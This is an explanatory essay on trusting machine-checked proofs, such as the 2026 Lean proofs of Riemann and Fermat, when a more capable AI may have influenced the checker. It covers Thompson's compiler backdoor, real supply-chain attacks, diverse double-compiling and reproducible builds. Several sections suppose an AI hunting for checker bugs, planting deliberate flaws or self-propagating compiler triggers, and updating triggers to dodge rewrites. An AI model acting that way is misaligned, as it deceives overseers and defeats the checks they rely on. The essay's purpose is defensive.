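# Can a proof checker be trusted if a more capable mind may have shaped it?

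## What has to be correct before a checked proof can be believed?

A proof checker is a computer program that reads a mathematical argument in a formal language and accepts or rejects it. Computer scientists began building such programs in the late 1960s and have since used them on long proofs, processor designs and software where a mistake would be expensive. A checker lets people accept a proof they could never have found, from a source they have no reason to trust. The party that supplies the proof is called the prover. When the prover is an AI system that is better than people at mathematics, and similar systems also write software and look for bugs in it, the prover may have influenced the checker. How much that matters depends on what has to be correct for the checker's verdict to be reliable.

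### Two proofs of 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. He had worked on it for about six weeks with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Instead of a full paper, he released a four-page note and code in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) puts the code at 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that this is far more than a person can digest. Yet a day later the Mathlib Initiative, which supports work on Lean's main library of mathematics, and the non-profit that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in the proof, based on about a day of running checkers.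 Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their joint statement.

The verdict has held since. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published two shorter versions of the proof, one of about 300,000 lines and one of about 76,000. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the shorter one a day later and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). A determined team might get through 76,000 lines, so it is no longer quite right to say that no person can read the proof. But for now, believing the result means trusting the checkers, because no human yet fully understands the proof, as the Oxford mathematician James Maynard has noted. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which reported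 his remark in December, also said that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize.

Nobody's belief in Fermat's Last Theorem depended on a machine check, because Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents turned a simplified form of that proof into about 13 million lines of Lean in eleven days, proving 29,511 theorems along the way. People wrote only the one-line statement of the goal, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. Human reviewers had checked Wiles's original proof. By Anthropic's account, he announced it in June 1993, reviewers took two months to ask the question that exposed a critical gap, and he needed a year to repair it, working part of that time with his former student Richard Taylor.

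### Why checking costs less than finding

Someone checking a proof follows steps that are already written down and doesn't have to search for them. For example, suppose an operation ∘ combines two things into a third and obeys the law x ∘ y = z ∘ w, so that every product equals every other product. Replacing z with y and w with x gives x ∘ y = y ∘ x in one step. Garrett Birkhoff proved that one such law implies another exactly when a finite chain of substitutions like this one leads from one side of the second law to the other. Anyone can check each step of a given chain without understanding why the chain works. But no procedure can decide in every case whether a chain exists, because there is no computable limit on how long it might have to be.

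Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025), in *The Equational Theories Project*, settled all 22,028,942 possible implications between 4,694 laws of this kind and had Lean check every answer. In the hardest case, the participants took several months to establish and write out that one particular law does not imply another. The resulting Lean proof has just over 4,000 lines. The Riemann proof also took much longer to find than to check. The search took six weeks, while one checker, nanoda, accepted the complete proof in about 28 minutes and another, con-leche, in a little over three.

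A formal proof includes every step, whereas an ordinary proof leaves out steps that a trained reader will fill in and uses words whose meaning depends on context. A formal proof starts from a fixed list of axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and every later line must follow from earlier ones by one of a fixed list of rules. Each rule is mechanical enough that a program can decide whether a step applies it correctly.

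### The kernel, and two ways to build around it

Nobody writes 17 million lines of such steps by hand. People and AI systems use a proof assistant, a program with shortcuts (Lean calls them tactics) that generate long stretches of formal proof at once. Tactics are large, often clever pieces of software and surely contain bugs, but the bugs can do little harm because everything a tactic produces goes to the kernel, the small part of the program that applies the rules and accepts or rejects the proof. If a bug leads to an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it. For this reason, *Trust*, a chapter in an online guide to Lean's checking procedure, excludes tactics from what must be trusted. The same holds for Claude, because the kernel checks its proposed steps in the same way.

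Two classic designs keep the decision in the kernel. In one, the system writes proofs out in full, as the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn had his do in the Automath project, which he started in 1967. A proof assistant meets what logicians now call the de Bruijn criterion if it produces complete proofs that a small, separately written program can recheck. A sceptic can then write or choose a checker and run it on the proof file, without having to trust the proof assistant.

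Robin Milner's Edinburgh LCF, first announced in 1975, did not need to store proofs in a file. It was written in ML, a programming language that lets a programmer define a type of value and restrict which code can create values of that type. LCF had a type for theorems, and only the kernel could create them, through functions that each carried out one rule of inference. For example, one function takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". Other code can call these functions in any order but cannot create a theorem any other way. Any value of the theorem type must therefore have come from a chain of correct inferences, so the chain itself does not have to be kept. This mattered in the 1970s because large proofs "tended to clog up the working space", according to the LCF manual, quoted in *50 years of proof assistants* (2025).

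Because LCF doesn't store proofs, a second party checking a stranger's theorem has to rerun the stranger's code inside its own checker and rely on the ML compiler to enforce the ban on forgery. A stored proof can be plain data that doesn't run. Lean follows de Bruijn's approach and stores full proofs, but building a Lean project the ordinary way also runs code that came with the project, in the same process as the kernel. *Verifying leangoppa* (2023), from cr.yp.to, warns that malicious code anywhere in Lean or in the project can spoil the verification. The November checkers therefore also worked from an export, a file that holds the definitions, statements and proofs but no executable code.

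### One run, layer by layer

Security engineers use the term "trusted computing base" for every component whose failure would make a verdict worthless, whatever the other components do. These components can be listed for one of the runs Andrew Sutherland of MIT carried out in November, in which nanoda read and accepted the exported Riemann proof.

The specification, which is the formal sentence being proved, has to be correct. A checker can establish that 17 million lines prove a certain sentence, but people have to judge whether that sentence is the Riemann Hypothesis. Maynard advised some care on this point in a news report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* In this case the prover did not choose the wording. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis well over a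 year earlier, and two comparison tools confirmed that the new library proves that statement. Sutherland also tested whether the proof yields other statements that mathematicians know to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which a subtly misworded version would probably fail to do. Fermat's statement is easier to check because it mentions only whole numbers. The Riemann statement depends on definitions of complex numbers and the zeta function, and an error in any of them would change its meaning. People don't need to check the thousands of intermediate theorems. If one of them fails to express what its author intended, the final theorem is still proved as long as the kernel accepts every step that leads to it.

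The axioms must also be true, because a false axiom lets a prover derive anything. The checkers therefore list every axiom that a proof uses. The Riemann and Fermat proofs both use only Lean's three standard axioms: that logically equivalent statements count as equal, that one may pick an element from any non-empty collection, and that related objects may be treated as the same. If an author had assumed the Riemann Hypothesis, it would appear in the list as a fourth axiom.

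The checker's own source code must also be correct, which means it must carry out the rules of Lean's logic and no others. Nanoda has to parse the export file correctly too, and for speed it may use someone else's library for arithmetic on large numbers, in which case that library must also be correct. The same is true of the Rust compiler, because nanoda is written in Rust and the program that ran in November was the executable file the compiler produced.

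The operating system and firmware load that file and feed it the proof. If they supply altered bytes, the program checks something other than the proof on the disk. The processor and memory then carry out billions of instructions over many minutes. Finally, a person reads a line of text in a terminal window. A program that prints "accepted" without checking anything can produce the same line.

*Validating a Lean Proof*, a section of the Lean Language Reference published by Lean's developers, recommends checking suspicious proofs with a tool called comparator. A person writes the theorem statement in a trusted file. Comparator then builds the proof in a sandbox, exports it, replays it through the kernel and compares its statement with the trusted one. The manual lists five remaining assumptions: that the logic is sound, that the kernel implements it correctly, that comparator connects these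 steps correctly, that the sandbox is secure, and that the trusted file contains no human error. Unlike *Trust*, the manual leaves out the compiler, the operating system and the hardware, presumably because ordinary users take them for granted.

Claude and Alpöge appear on neither list. If every layer works, the prover's honesty doesn't affect the verdict. This is why proofs are attractive as a basis for dealing with a stronger party.

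### Soundness on paper and soundness as built

A logic is sound if its rules never lead from true statements to a false one. A mathematical proof of soundness covers an idealised procedure. The program that implements the procedure can still omit a case, overflow a counter or reuse a cached result in the wrong context, even though the soundness theorem is correct.

The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test bench, runs proof checkers written in languages from Rust and Haskell to COBOL and TeX on the same test files, including 97 invalid proofs that every checker should reject. In the round under way in late November 2026, nine of the 36 listed entries accepted at least one invalid proof, and the worst, a Fortran program, accepted six. All 36 are meant to implement the same logic, so the difference between the nine and the rest lies in their code. Lean's official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97.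 That is good evidence about known mistakes but weaker evidence about others, since the test files come from errors that someone has already thought of.

Con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. In the arena, each rejected 94 of the 97 invalid files and declined to judge the other three. The formal proofs cover only the checkers as their authors modelled them, so the compiler, the operating system and the processor remain in the trusted computing base.

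### How the two kinds of error add up

Write ε for the chance that a perfectly working procedure accepts a false claim, and δ for the chance that at least one layer is flawed. A false claim can get through in the presence of a flaw, which has probability at most δ, or with every layer intact, in which case it needs luck of probability at most ε. So

P(a false claim is accepted) ≤ ε + δ.

For a checker like Lean's, ε is zero because checking a formal proof involves no chance, so the whole bound is δ. An interactive proof does involve chance, because the verifier asks random questions and a prover with a false claim will sometimes answer correctly by luck. In the textbook example, a prover claims to a colour-blind verifier that two balls differ in colour. The verifier hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls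 are the same colour, the prover can only guess, and passes each round with probability 1/2. The chance of passing 100 rounds with fresh coin tosses is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about 8 in 10³¹.

Now suppose that the verifier puts the chance of a flawed implementation at 1 in 1,000.

| Rounds | Protocol error ε | Bound ε + δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.501 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.00198 |
| 20 | 0.00000095 | 0.001001 |
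| 100 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 9 × 10⁻³⁰² | 0.001 |

Running more than about twenty rounds adds almost no assurance. The coin tosses are independent, so the chance that a cheating prover passes by luck shrinks with each round, but an implementation flaw affects every round. If the program that tosses the coin is predictable, a prover who has worked out the pattern answers correctly every time, whether there are 100 rounds or 1,000. A figure such as 2⁻¹⁰⁰ describes only the protocol. Quoting it as the chance of being fooled omits the chance of an implementation flaw, which is 27 orders of magnitude larger.

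The figure of 1 in 1,000 is made up. Nobody knows δ for a real checker. δ is more a degree of belief about a particular program and machine than a frequency anyone could measure.

### Three routes for a stronger mind

The bound assumes that any flaw in the checker will let the false claim through. That is much too pessimistic for an honest but error-prone prover. Suppose the checker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed checker wrongly accepts one mistaken proof in a billion. A mathematician's ordinary mistake then has a one in a trillion chance of being accepted, because the checker must be flawed and the proof must happen to trigger the flaw. But a prover that looks for the bad input can generate billions of candidates, or read the source code and work out which input the programmers forgot. Once it is good enough at this, the chance rises to 1 in 1,000. The rarity of the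 bad input protects the verifier only when proofs are produced without regard to where the bugs are.

One of three ways a more capable mind can affect a checker is by finding flaws that people left in it. This requires only a copy of the code, and it works even on a program that people finished before the AI system existed. For example, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug in July 2026 that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), though comparator already blocked that bug. *Validating a Lean Proof* counts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as "malicious" by definition, as a precaution and not as a judgment about motives.

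Running several checkers helps less against a deliberate search for flaws than against accidental errors. Hindustan Times gives the usual argument, that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. If two checkers each had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw, both would be flawed only once in a million. But a proof can exploit a different flaw in each checker. After a second July bug, which was exploitable even through comparator, Ramana Kumar wrote a proof that used it to get past Lean's kernel and an unrelated bug to get past nanoda (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.2*, 2026). Adding checkers also doesn't help if the specification is wrong, because they all use the same one.

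A stronger mind may also write some or all of the checker, in which case a flaw could be deliberate. The flaw would still be in the source code, where a good enough reader could find it. A stronger mind could end up writing the checker without anyone deciding that it should. Anthropic, whose model wrote the Fermat proof, offers research grants for projects that could include improving Lean or Mathlib, and a grantee would naturally use Claude for the work.

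A more capable mind may instead shape the tools that build the checker, especially the compiler. Even if people wrote every line of the checker themselves and found the source code correct, the executable could still accept a false proof.

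## How can a compiler plant a flaw that no source code shows?

Processors can't run the source code that people write and review, so a compiler translates it into an executable, a long series of machine instructions that hardly anyone reads. The Rust compiler that built nanoda is itself an executable, which an earlier version of the Rust compiler produced from source code. The chain goes back to a first compiler that programmers wrote in another language, OCaml. Building a compiler with an older or simpler one is called bootstrapping. If one compiler in the chain inserts extra instructions into the executables it produces, the source code won't show them, and later compilers in the chain may insert them too.

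### From Multics to Thompson's lecture

The idea came out of a security evaluation in the early 1970s, when Paul Karger and Roger Schell tried, on behalf of the US Air Force, to break into Multics, an operating system developed at MIT. Their 1974 report describes "trap doors", hidden code that lets an intruder back in. An intruder can put a trap door in a program's executable without changing the source, but it disappears the next time someone recompiles the program. Karger and Schell had put a trap door into one Multics routine when they learned that the maintainers were about to recompile it, so they chose a different routine.

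A trap door in the compiler could survive recompilation. The Multics PL/1 compiler was itself written in PL/1, so a tampered copy could insert trap doors whenever someone recompiled the operating system, and reinsert the tampering whenever someone recompiled the compiler. Karger and Schell didn't build this version, though they judged it practical. In their 2002 retrospective, *Thirty Years Later*, they rated their demonstration of planted malicious software "considerably more important" than any single flaw they had found in Multics.

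Ken Thompson, who created Unix with Dennis Ritchie at Bell Labs, read about the idea and built it. He lectured on it when he received the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, in October 1983. In the printed lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), he credits an "Unknown Air Force Document" and asks readers to help identify it.

### Thompson's three stages

Thompson starts with a program that prints its own source code. This sounds impossible, because a program that contained a copy of its own text would also have to contain a copy of the copy. The trick is to use one piece of text twice, as instructions and as data. Here is an English version:

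Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes exactly that line. A program built the same way can reproduce itself along with any amount of other code it contains.

In his next example, a fact survives in a compiler after someone deletes it from the source. C programmers write \v for the vertical tab, a character with the numeric code 11. The C compiler is a C program, and the natural way to write the part that handles \v is circular, because it tells the compiler to produce \v when it reads \v. A compiler from before \v existed rejects that line, so the programmer first writes the number 11 instead, compiles the source and installs the result. The new executable turns \v into 11, so it can compile the circular line, and the programmer can take the number out of the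 source. Every later compiler still produces 11 because it gets the number from the executable that built it, even though nobody could work out the number from the source code.

Thompson then combined the two ideas in an attack. He added two pieces of code to the C compiler's source. The first detected when the compiler was compiling login, the program that asks Unix users for their passwords, and made the compiled program accept a password of Thompson's choosing as well as the real one. The second detected when the compiler was compiling its own source and inserted both pieces into the new compiler, using the self-printing trick. Thompson compiled this source once, installed the executable and restored the original source. After that, anyone who recompiled login got a program with an extra password, "with no trace in source anywhere". Anyone who recompiled the compiler from the clean source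 got another tampered compiler.

Ken Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that he could have chosen an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode instead of a compiler, and that tampering would be harder to detect at lower levels.

### The code itself

Thompson remarked at a conference in March 2023 that nobody had asked him for the code since the lecture. Russ Cox, who worked on the programming language Go, asked him that September and published it with a commentary as *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023). The attack takes 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. Cox ran it on a simulated Unix system of the period, where the tampered compiler is 12,918 bytes, compared with 10,724 for the clean one. The file dates show that Thompson had finished by June 1975, eight years before the lecture.

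The code recognises its targets crudely, by checking each line of text as the compiler reads it. It identifies the login program by one exact line, and the compiler by several lines in a fixed order, because one of those lines is so ordinary that it could appear in other programs. If a programmer asks the compiler to print its intermediate text, the added code does nothing, because the printout would reveal it. Cox had expected something more elaborate. He later wrote a similar attack, also short, for the modern Go compiler.

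Thompson tried the attack on colleagues by arranging for another Bell Labs group, which worked on a version of Unix called PWB, to take a copy of the tampered compiler. Accounts of what happened next differ. John Mashey, who used one of the affected machines, wrote in 1982 that the attack was discovered through a function name that was in the executable but not in the source. *Need trojan horse info* (Plotnick, 1983) reproduces his message and one from Ritchie, who remembered that the attack lasted several months, until someone copied a clean executable from another machine. Thompson recalled in 2021 that, because of his bug, the compiler grew by one byte each time the group recompiled it, and that they tinkered with it until the flaw stopped copying itself. He wasn't sure they ever understood what they had. Linderman (2021), in *Thompson trojan put into practice*, thinks that a colleague,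 Larry Wehr, may have looked at the list of names because of the extra byte, which would fit both Mashey's and Thompson's accounts.

Mashey's account probably deserves the most weight, because he was among those who received the compiler and he wrote almost forty years before Thompson and Linderman did. Either way, a more careful author than Thompson would have fixed the bug and removed the name.

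### The same attack on a proof checker

To attack a proof checker, a compiler would have to recognise the checker's source code and produce an executable that accepts any proof containing a particular mark, such as a long number placed where it has no other effect. The executable would check every other proof exactly as the source code specifies. The compiler would also insert the same tampering into later versions of itself that it compiles. Anyone who knew the mark could then get a "proof" of any statement accepted, even a contradiction.

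Testing would almost certainly miss this. The checker would still reject all 97 invalid proofs in the Lean Kernel Arena, because none of them carries the mark. Karger and Schell protected their Multics trap door with a 72-bit key so that nobody would set it off by accident. With a mark of that length, a random file would trigger the flaw about once in 5 × 10²¹ attempts. A formal proof that the checker's source code is sound would still be correct, but the program that runs would not match that source code. Separately written checkers would help only if at least one came from an untampered compiler, since a single tampered compiler can contain code to tamper with each checker it builds.

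Unlike Thompson, the attacker has to leave evidence behind, because the prover can use the flaw only by handing over a false proof. Anyone can later run that proof through a checker built with a different compiler, and a single rejection would be enough to start an investigation. The attack is therefore most useful when people check a proof once and immediately do something irreversible, such as switching off a safeguard.

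### Can people defeat the attack by rewriting the program?

The attack works only if the compiler recognises its target. If someone at Bell Labs had renamed a variable in the line of login that the compiler matched, Thompson's extra password would have stopped working the next time login was compiled.

No procedure can decide in every case whether two programs do the same thing, as Silva and Pereira (2025) point out in *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers* when they discuss how hard it is to verify a compiler. The same result limits an attacker who wants a compiler to recognise proof checkers and plant a flaw in them. For any program P, one can write a new program that first runs P, discards the result and then works as a proof checker. The new program does the checker's job exactly when P eventually stops. A compiler that could recognise every possible proof checker, and nothing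 else, could therefore tell whether any program stops, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 to be impossible. So any such compiler either misses some versions of the checker or reacts to programs that aren't checkers.

Failing to recognise a target does the most damage to the attack when that target is the compiler. If a tampered compiler doesn't recognise the next version of its own source, it compiles that version without inserting the flaw, and the new executable is clean. The attack then ends, possibly without anyone noticing it. If the compiler mistakes another program for a target, it may break that program and lead someone to investigate. David Wheeler, whose dissertation *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) analyses the attack in detail, calls this susceptibility to failure "fragility".

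But attackers only have to recognise the programs that people will actually write, and most new versions of a compiler or a checker differ only a little from the last one. Wheeler also notes that an attacker can plant many narrow triggers, so that if an edit disables one, others still work. Suppose each trigger depends on one line of source, each line has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each new release unchanged, and any one working trigger is enough to reinsert the whole attack. After 20 releases, a single trigger has a 12 per cent chance of still working. With ten triggers, the chance that at least one still works is 73 per cent, and with fifty it is 99.8 per cent. The 90 per cent is invented, and real lines of code don't change independently, so a programmer who rewrites the compiler from scratch could remove all fifty triggers at once.

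An author far more capable than people could probably make a compiler that recognises a proof checker even after it has been rewritten from scratch, at least some of the time. Every checker for Lean has to read the same kind of file and apply the same rules of logic, however differently its source code is written. An experienced programmer would soon recognise an unfamiliar one, and no theorem rules out a program that can usually do the same. The recogniser must fit inside the compiler and run on every compilation without the author's help. Thompson's attack added about two kilobytes. Modern compilers can take up more than a hundred megabytes, which leaves room for something much more sophisticated, perhaps even a small trained model. However, a larger addition leaves more to find and may slow the compiler down more.

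An AI system that planted a flaw in a compiler may also still be contributing to it, in which case it can see changes coming and plant new triggers in time. If people ask the same system to rewrite the checker, it can keep the features that activate the old triggers. Rewriting the checker works best as a defence when people do it themselves, after the compiler's executable is fixed, and in a way the attacker couldn't have predicted.

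Steve Draper suggested something like this in 1984. He proposed writing a "paraphrase" compiler, which does the same job as the original in different wording, perhaps with a few dummy statements added. The tampered compiler wouldn't recognise it and would translate it correctly. The resulting clean executable could then compile the original compiler's source. Wheeler objects that this moves the weak point to the process that uses the paraphrase compiler. The objection is fair, but a paraphrase compiler written privately and used once is a much harder target than one that millions of people use.

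An attacker can also avoid the recognition problem for most of the attack. In *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tampered with strip, a small utility that removes unneeded information from finished programs, instead of the compiler. NixOS, a version of Linux, builds its software from a small set of ready-made programs that includes strip. The build process runs strip on nearly every new program, including the next copy of strip, so each tampered copy could tamper with its successor. Because strip never reads source code, the new copy would still be tampered with even if someone completely rewrote strip's source.

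The researchers built a complete graphical installer for NixOS this way. Of the 3,791 programs in it that they could start from a command line, 3,790 printed the harmless message used as the test marker. The exception was Firefox, whose build skips strip. Every package still built correctly and no functional test failed. The researchers deliberately made the prototype easy to detect, and it might not carry over directly to other versions of Linux, whose build processes differ. Printing the same message from every program is also easier than changing one program's verdict. An attack on a proof checker through strip would still have to find the checker and alter the right part of it, but only when it reached the checker. Until then, it could spread from copy to copy without having to detect any particular source code.

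### Tampering outside the laboratory

No publicly known attack has used Thompson's full method. Cox thinks nobody needs it, since there are far easier ways to get malicious code into other people's software. In several real attacks, though, the program users ran differed from the source code people could read.

In 2009 antivirus companies discovered Induc, a virus that infected installations of Delphi, a programming tool for Windows. Every program built with an infected copy carried the virus, and running one of those programs on another developer's computer infected the Delphi installation there. According to antivirus analyses from the time, Induc replaced a ready-compiled library file that Delphi adds to every program, though Wheeler describes it as modifying the compiler itself. It spread through the programs people ran, rather than through a compiler compiling its own source. It infected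 every program, so it didn't need to recognise any in particular. Replacing the library file with a clean copy removed the virus from Delphi.

XcodeGhost followed in 2015. Xcode is Apple's tool for building iPhone apps. Because downloads from Apple were slow in China, some developers there got copies from file-sharing sites. Someone had added malicious code to those copies, which then put it into the apps they built. The developers' source code was clean, and the infected apps, including a version of the messaging app WeChat, passed Apple's review and appeared in its App Store. XcodeGhost couldn't copy itself into the next version of Xcode, because Apple builds Xcode on its own machines. A developer could remove it by downloading Xcode from Apple and rebuilding the app.

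The attack on the software company SolarWinds, which came to light in 2020, was closer to Thompson's in that the implant had to recognise its target. According to Malka and colleagues, it watched for the compiler to start and then replaced a source file during the build. But the implant sat on the company's build system and did not corrupt the compiler itself.

The XZ Utils backdoor of 2024 was hidden in a widely used set of compression tools for Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for more than two years and became one of its maintainers. Jia Tan released archives whose build script contained instructions that weren't in the project's public source repository. These instructions extracted hidden code from files that looked like test data and built it into the compression library. On some Linux systems the server for remote logins loads that library, so the backdoor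 could have given its author access to many machines. The script acted only if it found signs that it was running as part of a package build for certain kinds of Linux. All the pieces were in files that anyone could download, and because nothing in the compiler carried the attack forward, a rebuild without the hidden instructions would have produced a clean library.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, found the backdoor while measuring something else. He might not have investigated if remote logins on his test machine hadn't been using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than they should. He also remembered some odd error messages from a memory-checking tool. He traced both problems to the compression library and reported the backdoor publicly on 29 March 2024. The affected versions had reached mainly testing and development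 releases of Linux.

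## Can a tampered compiler be detected or ruled out?

Freund found the XZ backdoor partly by luck. A well-made compiler attack might leave no clue to find by chance, so people need a test they can run deliberately. Having the compiler compile its own source code and checking that it produces itself again won't expose tampering, because a tampered compiler puts the tampering into the new copy. Compiling the same source with a different compiler will produce a different executable even if neither compiler has been tampered with, because each has its own way of turning source code into machine instructions. So a difference between the two executables isn't evidence of tampering.

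In 1998 Henry Spencer posted a few sentences online about a way to combine the two tests. David Wheeler named it diverse double-compiling, worked it out in a 2005 conference paper, *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, and extended it in his 2009 dissertation.

### Two compilations and a comparison

The suspect compiler, A, is an executable file. Its makers claim that it is what the compiler produces when it compiles its own source code, s. The second compiler, T, is any other compiler that can compile s.

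First, the tester uses T to compile s and gets an executable, B. Its bytes look nothing like A's, because T chose the machine instructions. But B is still a translation of s, so it works as the compiler that s describes. Next, the tester uses B to compile s again and gets C. Finally, the tester compares C with A, byte by byte. If c(s, X) stands for the executable that compiler X produces from s, the test asks whether

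A = c(s, c(s, T)).

If A is honest, A and B are two translations of the same program. Their instructions and speed may differ, but they must give the same output for the same input. Given s, A produces a copy of itself, so B must also produce a copy of A, and that copy is C. If A carries Thompson's attack and T doesn't, T adds no hidden code to B, and B adds none to C. A contains hidden code, so A and C differ.

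An older version of a compiler, its parent, has often compiled the current one. The dissertation *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* covers this case too. There, T compiles the parent's source, and the resulting executable compiles s.

Wheeler used Prover9, a program that searches for proofs, to prove two main results. The first is that if T translated the parent's source correctly and C matches A, then A does what its source code says. The second is that an untampered A will always match if certain conditions hold. The makers must have built A the way they claim. The parent must be deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, so a compiler that writes the current time into its output fails this condition. T must support any non-standard language features that the source uses, and it must not contain an attack that affects this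 compilation. The operating system and the program that compares the files must also be free of tampering.

T itself doesn't have to be deterministic. It may even contain malicious code, as long as that code stays inactive during the test, but a tester can rarely prove that the code stayed inactive. Wheeler describes a passed test as "not a mathematical proof, but more like a legal one".

A match shows only that the executable corresponds to the source. If the source contains a trap door, so does the executable, and someone has to read the source to find it. An attacker could also put the tampering into the source of one release and remove it from the next, hoping that nobody reads the tampered source. Later compilers would still carry it. Wheeler calls this a "pop-up" attack and recommends running the test on every release before using it to compile another.

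### What happened when Wheeler tried it

Wheeler first tested TinyCC, a small C compiler by Fabrice Bellard. He acted as a user who had only the executable and the source, and used GCC, the standard free compiler on Linux, as T. The files didn't match. After much searching, he traced the mismatch to two innocent bugs in TinyCC. It mishandled certain conversions of 8-bit numbers, so a copy of TinyCC compiled by itself sometimes chose a longer form of an instruction than a copy compiled by GCC. It also stored some numbers in twelve bytes but set only ten of them, leaving two bytes of junk that varied between builds. Once Wheeler worked around both bugs in the source, the files were identical.

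Next he tried diverse double-compiling on a compiler he knew to be malicious. Wolfgang Goerigk had written two small compilers for the language Lisp, one correct and one that tampered with a login program. Both compiled an ordinary program to the same instructions, and both could reproduce themselves from the correct source. The method distinguished them, and a listing of the differences showed references to the login program, which a correct compiler would not need.

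GCC was harder to test. Wheeler and a colleague, Aaron Hatcher, first tried to reproduce the GCC that came with Fedora, a version of Linux, but failed because the Fedora project hadn't recorded everything that went into the build. So Wheeler built his own copy of GCC and tested that, with Intel's C compiler as T. He used version 3.0.4 because Intel's compiler rejected the source of the three newer versions he tried. The files still differed at first. GCC's build scripts were supposed to rebuild a library called libiberty at each stage but copied the old one instead, so the finished compiler mixed the output of two different compilers. Once Wheeler corrected the scripts and used the same directory name in both builds, every byte matched.

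This trial showed that the method works on a compiler of industrial size. It isn't evidence that the copies of GCC in use at the time were clean, because Wheeler had built the test copy himself. He also left out the assembler, the linker and the C library, any of which could carry an attack. In a 2009 mailing-list exchange about *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Gadi Evron objected that the chain of trust continues past the compiler to something people take on blind faith. Wheeler replied that a tester can treat such components as part of the compiler and test them too. This works only for components whose source code is available, and it gives the tester more code to read.

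In each of these trials except Goerigk's malicious compiler, the mismatches had harmless causes, which Wheeler took a long time to find. A project that sees mismatches every month will probably learn to dismiss them, and could then miss one caused by an attack. The test becomes much more useful once untampered builds routinely match.

### Many builders and one compiler

The reproducible-builds movement has spent more than ten years on that problem. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, tools and instructions can recreate the executable bit for bit. Many people can then build the program separately and compare their results with the copy that users download. Holger Levsen, who has worked on this for the Linux distribution Debian since 2014, lists the usual obstacles as "timestamps, timestamps, timestamps" and then build paths, the names of the directories where a build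 took place. *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026) reports that developers had fixed 4,347 bugs of this kind in Debian by May 2026.

Debian's rebuilding service takes each package that the project distributes, sets up the recorded build environment and tries to produce the same file. Levsen gave these figures for ordinary 64-bit PCs:

| Debian release | Packages built for this processor type | Packages shared by all processor types |
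|---|---|---|
| Debian 13 "trixie" | 95.6% reproduced, 803 source packages failed | 91.7% reproduced, 2,001 failed |
| Debian 14 "forky", in development | 97.2% reproduced, 512 failed | 98.3% reproduced, 419 failed |

By contrast, results have worsened on an older test service run by the Reproducible Builds project. The service deliberately varies the build environment to find packages with hidden dependencies on it. In October 2025 the project counted 96.3 per cent of forky's packages as reproducible on 64-bit PCs. A copy of its figures from June 2026 gives 95.4 per cent, and the number of packages that built but didn't reproduce had risen from 761 to 1,256.

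*In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory* (Rudra, 2026) reported that since 9 May Debian's software has blocked packages that fail the reproducibility test from entering the next release. But according to Levsen, the block applies only to new packages and to packages that used to be reproducible and no longer are. Other packages that fail can stay for now, and maintainers can ask for exceptions.

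Rebuilding catches an attacker who has broken into the machine where a project builds its software, as happened at SolarWinds. An honest person who builds the same source on another machine gets a different file, which reveals the attack. Rebuilding wouldn't have caught the XZ backdoor, because anyone who built a package from Jia Tan's archives would have reproduced the backdoor exactly.

It also needs several independent people to do the rebuilding. Levsen counts about five or six rebuilding services for Debian, about five for Arch, and one for Fedora. He appealed for more by asking his audience, "do you really want to put all your trust in me???"

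Adding rebuilders doesn't help if they all use the same tampered compiler. Debian's service installs the tool versions recorded for the original build, so it uses the same compiler that Debian used. If that compiler inserts a trap door into nanoda, every rebuilder will build nanoda with the trap door, and their files will match. Rebuilding also shouldn't reveal the tampered strip utility that Malka and colleagues put into NixOS, since everyone who rebuilds the system from the same starting programs should get the same marked files.

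Still, reproducible builds provide a full record of the build and an assurance that an honest rebuild will match, both of which Wheeler lacked when he tried to test Fedora's GCC. Someone running diverse double-compiling on a reproducible compiler can start from that record and change only the first compiler in the chain.

### Starting from 357 bytes

A compiler attack can persist only in an executable that someone uses to build the next compiler. If people could build every compiler from source, starting with a program small enough to check each byte by eye, they would rule out such an attack.

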